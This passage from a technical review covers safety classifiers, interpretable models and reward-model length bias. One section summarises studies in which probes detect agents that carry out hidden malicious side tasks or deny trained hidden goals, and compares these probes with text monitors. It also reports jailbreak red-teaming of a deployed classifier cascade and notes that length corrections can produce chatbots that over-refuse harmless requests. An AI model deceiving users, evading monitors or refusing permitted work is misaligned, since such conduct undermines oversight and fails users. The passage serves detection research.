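Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting it block anyone. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the conversations that the probe flagged.

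| System | Relative computation | Refused traffic | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Two language models in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe and language model in a cascade | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The refusal rate reported here for the previous generation is much lower than the 0.38% in an earlier paper, and a cascade without a probe refused less often than the final system. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore that it cuts computation eightfold compared with that cascade.

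It is less certain that the new system is harder to break. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The same number of attempts would be expected to find about two in the cascade without a probe and about four in the previous generation. The difference between one and two could easily be due to chance.

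Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less strongly correlated than those of two text classifiers, which is another reason to expect a benefit from combining the first pair. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than averaging the two text classifiers. They chose the weights for each average on the test data, which slightly favors the averages, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

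Google has also deployed probes in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their study informed this deployment, but they give no error rates for the deployed probes.

### Mixed results on deception

Some developers want probes to detect when an AI agent is deceiving its user. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that contradicted a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary job and secret instructions to do something else as well. After each action, they added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

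The best probes narrowly beat the best text monitors on AUROC. They scored 0.987 against 0.977 in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks with hidden side tasks, and 0.980 against 0.976 in BashArena, a similar test on computer systems. The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate. When the agent was the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the malicious steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

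These comparisons favor the probes in some ways. The text monitors couldn't read the agent's private reasoning, which often reveals a plan. Commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 also did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data, and they compared the best of four probes with the monitors.

The best probes were nonlinear, and one was a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models. When Kimi K3 was the agent in SHADE-Arena, a combination of linear probes from several layers had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the two most elaborate probes. On the other large models, the AUROCs of the four kinds of probe were within 0.05 of each other.

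Other studies disagree about whether probes are better than text monitors. According to a summary by Hollinsworth and colleagues, probes were at least as good as text monitors at predicting from a model's written reasoning whether its answer would be unsafe, and at recognizing deliberately false answers to dangerous questions. But access to models' internals didn't help an AI agent audit them, and one study found probes ineffective at exposing hidden goals. The kind of deception may matter, since *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the best single linear probe averaged an AUROC of only 0.721 across ten datasets.

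A text monitor can't detect a lie that reads the same as an honest answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, although only one had been trained to pursue it. With the models' reasoning removed, the conversations looked alike, but a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The results were weaker for some other hidden goals, and the probe's median AUROC across eight such models was 0.908. Asking each model whether it had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities of "no" and "yes", gave a median of 0.913.

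## Interpretable models for text and images

Word-frequency classifiers use inputs that people can read, but linear probes were far more accurate on unfamiliar text in McKenzie and colleagues' tests. Several groups have tried to get both readability and accuracy by using a neural network to produce features that people can name, then adding up those features with visible weights.

### What single words and pixels leave out

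"The guard shot the intruder" and "the intruder shot the guard" describe different events with the same words. A classifier that counts words gives both sentences this score:

b + 2 × w(the) + w(guard) + w(shot) + w(intruder)

where b is the starting value and each w is a learned weight. Boosted trees or a neural network wouldn't help, because any model built on counts alone gets identical inputs for the two sentences.

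Counting pairs of neighboring words distinguishes these sentences, since only one contains "guard shot". But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million ordered pairs, and most never occur in the training data, so the classifier has no weights for them. A word in between also breaks the pair, so "The guard calmly shot the intruder" doesn't contain "guard shot".

How much this matters depends on the data. Word counts nearly matched fine-tuned language models on jailbreaks from familiar sources, where wrappers probably gave many attacks distinctive wording. Word counts are less suited to prompts like "How to kill someone?" and "How to kill a computer process?", which *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) contrasts. A negative weight for "process" would fix this pair, but it would also lower the score of a question about killing someone in the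 process of a robbery.

Language models' internal states contain information about which meaning of a word applies. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a detector that uses these states and a few words about weapons and violence, but no training examples. It separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99 on eight models. When the harmless prompts used violent wording, such as "kill a runaway process", it still reached 0.86 to 0.95 on seven of the eight.

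A single pixel is even less informative than a single word. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and the task is to detect an edge, meaning that the pixels differ. A weighted sum would have to put (0,1) and (1,0) above some threshold, and (0,0) and (1,1) below it. But

score(0,1) + score(1,0) = 2b + w₁ + w₂ = score(0,0) + score(1,1)

so no weights can do this. A small decision tree can handle two pixels, but a photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and a bird's wing could be anywhere in it.

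Using fewer inputs usually makes a model for tabular data easier to read, but Rudin and colleagues point out that using only a few pixels doesn't make an image classifier interpretable. For images and other raw data, they divide the computation into extracting features and combining them. A person may be unable to follow how a feature was extracted but can check whether it is there by looking at the image. This is a weaker standard than following a model from input to output, and they accept that some models are only partially interpretable.

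### Classifiers on sparse features

Sparse features like those in Fomin's prompt-injection study come from a network called a sparse autoencoder. It turns a language model's activations, a, into the long, mostly zero list of features, f, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

f = σ(W(a − d) + e)

reconstruction = Df + d

W, D, d and e are learned, and σ sets small values to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between a and its reconstruction, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of nonzero features low. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one concept. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance. After training, a person or another language model names a feature by examining the texts on which it is active.

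In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features make better classifiers. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The baselines, which included logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network, used the raw activations of the same language model, Gemma-2-9B.

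The researchers imagined a developer who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. With sparse features among the options, this developer would choose them for 14 of the 113 tasks and get slightly worse test results on average. Sparse features also brought no overall benefit when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage. Their sparse classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token of each text. Giving the sparse classifiers each feature's highest value anywhere in the text raised the share to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that could use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

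A sparse classifier can be a useful interpretable baseline even if it is less accurate than one that uses the raw activations. If the difference were small and people could read its 16 features, a company might reasonably accept the lower accuracy. On Fomin's held-out prompt-injection datasets, the sparse classifier was substantially less accurate for one language model and more accurate for another.

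Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to tell why sparse autoencoders fall short. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. They treated each feature an autoencoder learned as a detector for the true feature it matched best. The best autoencoder had an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the raw activations reached 0.974.

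Logistic regression had an advantage here because it was trained on labels for each true feature, whereas autoencoders are trained without labels. The autoencoders also had room for only 4,096 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this limit because they expect real language models to have more features than any autoencoder can hold. The artificial activations were otherwise as favorable to the autoencoders as possible, since each one was a sum of fixed directions, the structure that sparse autoencoders are designed for.

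### Can people trust the names?

A list of 16 weights is readable only if the features are labelled correctly. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, a single feature identified places in Italy almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989), but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who read that label would have misunderstood what the classifier detected.

A feature's name can also be roughly right but too broad. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. The feature represented an English expression more than the idea of a living room. A safety feature named "requests for weapons" could similarly miss requests in other languages, and users couldn't tell this from its name.

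The features did reveal one shortcut. On a dataset of human and AI-written text, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The researchers checked the data and found that AI texts more often ended in a period and human texts in a space. They then found the same problem with ordinary logistic regression by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where its scores were highest.

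The features can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same data with different random starting values. They ranked features by how much the language model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, an older language model, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Two developers with the same model and data could therefore give different reasons for the same decision.

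Delisle and Tan traced this to one direction in the activations that accounted for most of their variation. Each autoencoder had split this direction among a different set of features. Removing it before training and adding it back to the reconstruction raised the share of recurring top features to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But 32% to 56% of all features still had no match. The problem also depends on the model, since the top features of Gemma-2-9B were mostly stable without the correction.

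### Prototype networks

For images, Rudin's group has built networks that classify by comparing parts of a picture with parts of known examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced one called ProtoPNet and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network divides the photo into a 7-by-7 grid and describes each patch with a few hundred numbers.
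2. The network compares every patch with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is the description of a patch from a real training photo.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the closest patch.
4. It adds up the similarities with learned weights to get a score for each species.

The similarity depends on the distance d between the two descriptions:

similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

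where ε is a tiny constant. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. In one photo of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype with a similarity of 6.5 and the wing matched another with 4.4. A person can look at both pairs of patches and check the addition.

Chen and colleagues compared each ProtoPNet with the same image network without prototypes, using cropped photos:

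| Image network | Accuracy with prototypes | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the others by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. With prototypes, ResNet152 made about 19% more mistakes. On cropped photos, adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best competitor's 85.4%. But the combined model has 6,000 prototypes, and black boxes usually improve when combined too. On uncropped photos, the combination reached 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best black box.

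Rudin and colleagues compare this kind of model to a real estate agent who prices a house by showing how its roof and backyard compare with those of similar houses. The analogy is partly fair, but a buyer could ask the agent why two roofs are comparable, while ProtoPNet provides only a distance between two lists of unnamed numbers. Two patches might match because of their color, texture or shape, and the photos don't always show which.

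*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a separate method that estimates which visual traits produced a match, such as a pelican's white color. This is useful, but it explains part of the model afterwards, which interpretable models are supposed to make unnecessary. The paper also repeated the original training procedure and got 78.3% accuracy instead of the published 80.2%, for reasons its authors couldn't identify.

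### Concept bottlenecks

A concept-bottleneck model predicts named properties from an image, then predicts the label from those properties alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used 112 properties, such as wing color and beak shape, to identify bird species, and 10 clinical signs to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. If the model wrongly detects a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that value and get a new prediction.

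Koh and colleagues trained the two parts either separately or together. Joint training minimizes

label loss + λ × concept loss

so a small λ lets the model adjust its concepts to predict the label better. On birds, the jointly trained model was 80.1% accurate, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. Training the parts separately, which gives the model less freedom to change what the concepts mean, reduced accuracy to about 76%.

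On knee x-rays, the bottleneck model had a slightly lower typical error than the ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level scale). However, its second part was a small neural network, so a doctor could read the ten clinical signs but not how the model combined them.

Rudin and colleagues cite ProtoPNet and the work of Koh and colleagues as evidence that interpretable vision networks "do not sacrifice accuracy but gain substantial interpretability". The x-ray result fits this claim, but the bird results support only the weaker claim that the loss in accuracy is often small.

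Newer concept bottleneck models may avoid the loss in accuracy. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports a model that selects its own concepts and matches its black-box teacher on most of six image datasets. It beats the teacher on a flower dataset and comes within two points of it on dog and skin-lesion datasets. Some earlier designs closed the gap by adding unnamed numbers alongside the concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that this undermines interpretability because part of the prediction then bypasses the concepts.

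### Does "curved beak" mean a curved beak?

Even without a bypass, a concept score can depend on something other than the concept. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on people's yes-or-no labels for the same 112 properties in each bird photo. The best one identified the species 37.5% of the time, about half the accuracy of typical bottleneck models. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since only one person labeled each photo and yes-or-no labels leave out shades of color. But the concept scores in bottleneck models seem to carry much more information about the bird than the named properties can express.

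The training labels make this possible because Koh and colleagues gave every photo of a species the same properties, decided by majority vote, to remove annotators' mistakes. A model can recognize the species from the whole photo and then fill in its usual properties, including the color of legs that are out of view. The species-level labels match the descriptions of individual photos only about 82% of the time. A model that detected what was visible in each photo should match the species-level labels about as often, but bottleneck models match them about 95% of the time.

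Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In a popular design with extra unnamed numbers, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. But the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so the blurring removed information the model used.

The researchers then built a model that had to compute each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. A simple classifier on these scores identified 43% of the birds, compared with 72% when the scores could draw on most of the image. The patch model still often used the head to predict properties of the wings, body and tail, because the head is a good clue to the species. This bias shrank when the researchers trained the model on the descriptions of individual photos.

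Someone who corrects "curved beak" after looking at the beak may therefore be changing a number that the rest of the model uses as evidence about the species. In that case, the name is misleading even though the weights are visible and the arithmetic is right. High accuracy can't rule this out, either in Koh and colleagues' model or in a newer one.

### Named features for prompts

The same design could work for safety classification. A language model could answer ten yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it asks for instructions and whether following them could injure someone. A point score would then add up the answers. A moderator could check each answer against the prompt and see how much it contributed to the verdict, without understanding the language model.

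Some recent classifiers have part of this design. Akinrele and Gowda's boundary score assigns visible points to named items, but they used it only alongside other models. Islam and Surdeanu describe R²-Guard, a 2025 system that combines manually defined safety categories in a probabilistic model. They criticize it as slow and only partly explainable, though they were promoting a competing approach. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) includes a logistic regression with 384 weights among its classifiers. Anyone can print the weights, but they apply to the dimensions of an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from the prompt, so they are no more readable than a probe's.

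The bird experiments suggest how a point score for prompts could go wrong. A language model might recognize a prompt as an attack and then answer "yes" to every question whose answer is usually "yes" for attacks. Developers could check for this by deleting the passage that supports one answer. That answer should change, and answers about the rest of the prompt should mostly stay the same. Developers should also label the features prompt by prompt, because giving every prompt in a category the same answers would recreate the problem seen in the bird experiments.

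### Guards that highlight words

Islam and Surdeanu's own guard model, LEG, highlights the words that supposedly justify its verdict. It is a DeBERTa language model with two outputs, one that labels the whole prompt and one that labels each word.

To get training labels for the words, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, so one of the two questions always contained a false assumption. They kept only the highlighted words that appeared in both answers, and only if GPT-4o mini rejected the false assumption and accepted the true one.

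They also trained the same language models without word labels, which shows what the highlighting costs. These are F1 scores as percentages, with each model tested on the dataset it had trained on:

| Dataset | Small, verdict only | Small, with highlighting | Large, verdict only | Large, with highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
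| ToxicChat | 76.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 78.6 |

The large model (304 million parameters) lost nothing, while the small one (86 million) lost almost eight points on ToxicChat. But LEG is a black box with an extra output, so the large model's result doesn't show that a readable model can match a black box. Both outputs use the same hidden activations, and the verdict isn't calculated from the highlighted words. Nobody can follow how the network classifies "kill" as dangerous in one prompt and harmless in another.

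The highlighting is still informative. When Islam and Surdeanu hid the top three highlighted words in each AEGIS2.0 prompt, the large model's F1 fell from 87.8 to 37.8, so its verdicts clearly depended on those words. Any competent classifier would react similarly, though, since "How to kill someone?" is no longer obviously harmful without "kill". On WildGuardMix, F1 fell only from 88.0 to 77.7, so the model still caught most harmful prompts from the remaining words. A moderator who looked only at the top three would have missed those words.

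A guard model from October 2026 gives even less assurance. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) instructs a language model to weigh the safe and unsafe readings of a prompt without writing out its reasoning. The model then outputs its verdict, followed by a list of the exact words it flags as unsafe. Because the list comes after the verdict, it can't have influenced it.

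## Reward models and response length

A shortcut in a reward model does more damage than one in a guard model, because developers use the reward model's scores to train another model, which learns to produce whatever the shortcut rewards. The best-known shortcut is response length.

### A reward that only counts tokens

A shorter way to write the preference formula from RewardBench 2 is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

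and r is the reward model's score. For every pair in the training data, the loss is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). It is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, whatever people's reasons for choosing them.

The simplest interpretable baseline replaces the neural network with a token count:

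r(a) = β × number of tokens in a

Suppose β is 0.002 and one answer is 300 tokens longer than the other. The reward gap is 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65, so the baseline predicts that people will prefer the longer answer 65% of the time. The size of β affects only how confident the prediction is. With any positive β, the baseline picks the longer answer, so its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the longer answer won. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that this share is 56% to 63% for open preference datasets.

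### Training a chatbot to write longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made the length-only reward well known. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores a language model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its original behavior.

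On WebGPT, a dataset of questions with long answers, this training increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. Singhal and colleagues then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. The gain in reward between these answers was only 2% of the total gain. The share was 27% on RLCD, a dataset of conversations, and 53% on Stack, a dataset of technical questions.

They also repeated the training without a reward model, using this formula instead:

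reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length on WebGPT was 156 tokens. An answer of exactly that length gets a reward of 1, and one of 78 tokens gets 0.5. Unlike β × tokens, this reward doesn't encourage endless answers. The table shows how often simulated judges, built from OpenAI's models, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The last column shows the results of picking the longest of eight answers from the original model instead of training it.

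| Dataset | Learned reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

With 500 test prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance, so the length-only reward tied with the reward models.

On WebGPT, the length-only reward produced answers averaging 118 tokens that did better than the longest of eight, which averaged 141, so the judges probably did not simply prefer longer text. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more description. Without the penalty, the length-only reward won just 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

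Despite the tie, the reward models could have learned more than length. On pairs of existing answers, they were 61.5% accurate on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. If the longer answer wins at most 63% of the time, the RLCD model beat the token count by at least 17 points. The WebGPT model's lead was at most about six points. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

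### How later benchmarks handle length

AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, which use language models to judge chatbots' answers, now correct for length. According to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), they fit a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from length and other inputs, then predict the preferences again without the length term. In the invented case above, the 65% would fall to 50%, because length accounted for the whole preference. The paper cautions that developers may still game the corrected score.

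RM-Bench, a test of reward models, controls for length and formatting in its questions. A language model rewrote each correct and incorrect answer so that it exists in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, the incorrect answer does in the three Hard ones, and the styles match in the three Normal ones.

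This design makes it possible to estimate how a token count would do. If correct and incorrect answers in the same style are about equally long, each Easy pair that the count gets right has a Hard counterpart that it gets wrong. Its average should therefore be close to 50%, the same as guessing. The other rows are published scores that Wang and colleagues list:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
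|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token count (estimate) | high | about 50% | low | about 50% |
| Skywork v0.2 (Gemma 2, 27B) | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 67.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1, 70B) | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 75.4% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B, 40M version) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

The Gemma-based model scored below chance on the Hard pairs, which suggests that it relied heavily on style. The leading model scored only four points lower on the Hard pairs than on the Easy ones, so length and formatting can't explain much of its performance. Its developers achieved this mostly by collecting and filtering tens of millions of answer pairs.

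The same reasoning doesn't work for Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2, because its four answers per prompt aren't matched in style. Choosing answers by token count could score well above or below the 25% expected from guessing. Anyone with the benchmark's answers could measure this in minutes, and the result would be a more informative baseline than 25%.

### What people reward in an answer

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured which readable features are associated with high ratings. They used PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people talked to 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers calculated 12 features for each of 29,347 answers and fitted a linear model to the ratings, comparing answers to the same prompt and controlling for which language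 model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

| Feature, one standard deviation higher | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association, at 5.56 points, but that is modest given that the best and worst answers to a prompt typically differed by 52 points. Relevance ranked second, but it isn't fully readable because it is the similarity between two lists of numbers that a neural network computed, one from the prompt and one from the answer.

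Chen and colleagues then applied these weights to later turns of the conversations. The weights identified the preferred answer in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, where guessing would get 50%. This was a hard test because both answers in each pair came from the same model and probably resembled each other. On opening prompts, where the answers came from different models, a linear model got 65.8% of pairs right for people whose ratings weren't used to train it. Its inputs also included which language model had written each answer, which probably helped a lot.

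Replacing the readable model with boosted trees raised accuracy by 1.11 points. The readable model therefore came close to a black box with the same inputs, as it did on the credit-scoring data. The study didn't include a reward model that takes the answers themselves as input, so it can't show how much the features miss.

### What do readable features add to a text model?

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave four features to reward models that already read the text. They used a large collection of answer pairs from Anthropic, with 8,550 pairs for testing. The results for their best model were:

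| Inputs | AUROC | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

These figures measure what the features add to a neural network. They give little indication of how well the features work alone, because Oprea and Bâra report no model that uses only the features. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough estimate for length. It used a version of the same Anthropic collection, and the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of its test pairs. If the two test sets are similar, a token count would recover about 36% (8/22) of the text model's gain over guessing, by the formula for baseline strength.

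The 11-point gain from all four features is surprisingly large, because a network that reads the text should be able to detect a refusal or estimate the length by itself. The features also barely differed between chosen and rejected answers, which averaged 956 and 940 characters and both had refusal rates of 72% to 73%. A rate that high in ordinary conversations suggests that the refusal detector was counting many answers that weren't refusals.

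Oprea and Bâra attribute the gain to interactions, where a feature may matter only in combination with other features or with the text. Training boosted trees on the four features alone would help test this. If the trees did little better than 58%, the useful combinations would have to involve the text. The combined model wouldn't be interpretable in either case, because it multiplies the readable features by the network's hidden activations.

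### Removing the preference for length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token:

corrected reward = r(a) − β × number of tokens in a

Suppose a 1,000-token answer scores 5.0 and a 700-token answer scores 4.6. With a length penalty β of 0.002 per token, the corrected scores are 3.0 and 3.2, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token is often the wrong way to correct for length. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. Because the network has a single input, anyone can plot what it learned. The reward rose almost in a straight line for short answers, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. A fixed deduction per token would therefore penalize long answers too much.

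They then retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer correlated with this curve. It became less accurate on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, more accurate on the others, and slightly less accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues point out that a token count would be right on every pair of the first kind regardless of what the answers said, so lower accuracy on those pairs may be a good sign. That is fair, but the loss could also mean that the correction removed some of the credit that longer answers deserved.

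Wang and colleagues changed the training data instead. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would affect a reward model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. They then chose weights that should make the model better on Hard pairs and worse on Easy ones, and retrained it. To check whether these estimates were necessary, they trained a control model with weights based only on the difference in word count within each pair.

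| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Estimated from RM-Bench | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Based on word count | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The control is a full neural reward model trained on reweighted data, so its scores don't show how a token count would perform. Its accuracy on Easy pairs fell below 50%, which means it had learned the opposite shortcut and favored short answers.

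The formula for its weights explains why. For pairs with a fairly typical difference in length, it works out at roughly

weight = 0.97 − 2.47 × z

where z is how far the chosen answer's lead in words lies above the average lead, in standard deviations. At z = 1 the weight is −1.5. Wang and colleagues handle a negative weight by swapping the chosen and rejected answers, so the control presumably learned from many pairs to favor the answer that people had rejected. A gentler version might have done much better. They acknowledge that they didn't tune it, and they ran it only once.

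The comparison shows that their method did more than penalize length. However, they used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, and the reweighted model did slightly worse on it than the original.

### When is a longer answer better?

Whether a preference for length is a bias depends on what the extra words add. A longer answer may include a step the reader needs, or it may just repeat earlier points. Longer answers also tend to contain more errors, as the hallucination tests showed. A correlation between length and reward can't distinguish these cases.

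*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school math problems to separate length from correctness. Each problem had a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words), and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the short version or the wordy one.

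None of the five reward models they tested did so. An older one based on DeBERTa was no better than guessing when the solutions were of similar length, but usually preferred the correct solution once it was made wordier. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias. Adding words to a correct solution made them more likely to prefer the incorrect one.

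Fein and colleagues reduced both biases with a linear probe. They subtracted the average activations for concise solutions from those for wordy ones, which gives a direction p for wordiness, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every answer:

corrected h = h − (p·h) p

This narrowed the gap between wordy and concise solutions without making the models worse at recognizing correct ones. The same method didn't work well for sycophancy, the tendency to reward answers that agree with the user, apparently because no single direction captures it.

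In safety data, the longer response is often better because the worse one wrongly refuses a harmless question, and refusals are usually short. For example, RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang and colleagues' reweighting reduced accuracy on the Easy pairs of this kind from 96.3% to 52.2%, averaged over five runs.

They traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Their method had given these pairs very little weight and swapped the labels of 27% of them. Restoring the pairs' normal weight brought accuracy back to 83.0% and kept the improvement on Hard pairs. A developer who removes a length bias without checking such pairs could end up with a chatbot that refuses more harmless requests.

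Methods that aim for no correlation between reward and length can penalize an accurate reward model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats length, tone and sycophancy together as shortcuts, and adds a training penalty for any correlation between these features and the reward. If helpful answers in the data really are longer than refusals, an accurate model's rewards will correlate with length, and the penalty will push against that correlation.

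People also differ in how much they want to read. In the PRISM conversations, half the answers had 57 words or fewer. At least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other ratings. Length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, so no single β fits every person and request.

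Raters in PRISM also judged longer answers to be more factual, but Chen and colleagues didn't check the facts. Some of the preference for longer answers could therefore come from people mistaking length for accuracy. Testing this would require checking the answers' claims and comparing ratings of longer and shorter answers that are equally accurate.

### Rubrics and written reasons

A rubric, or checklist, is the most obvious way to make a reward readable. Developers write down what a good answer should contain and give each item a weight:

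reward = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

where each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. For a question about a headache, naming the likely cause might earn 3 points, listing warning signs 2 points and avoiding jargon 1 point. An answer that does the first two scores 5, and anyone can see why it missed the last point.

If a language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, the reward is only partly interpretable, like the bird classifiers with named properties. The model's judgment of "avoids jargon" might depend on whether the answer seems good overall. A rubric can also reintroduce the length shortcut. If every item rewards including something, an answer can gain points from extra sentences without risking a deduction. Comparing rubric scores with token counts would reveal this, and an item that deducts points for irrelevant material might reduce it.

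Some reward models learn a similar structure from data. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict a separate score for each of several named qualities. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model of this type, averaged 69.2% on RM-Bench, almost the same as the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model in the table above but far below the best black box's 96.0%.

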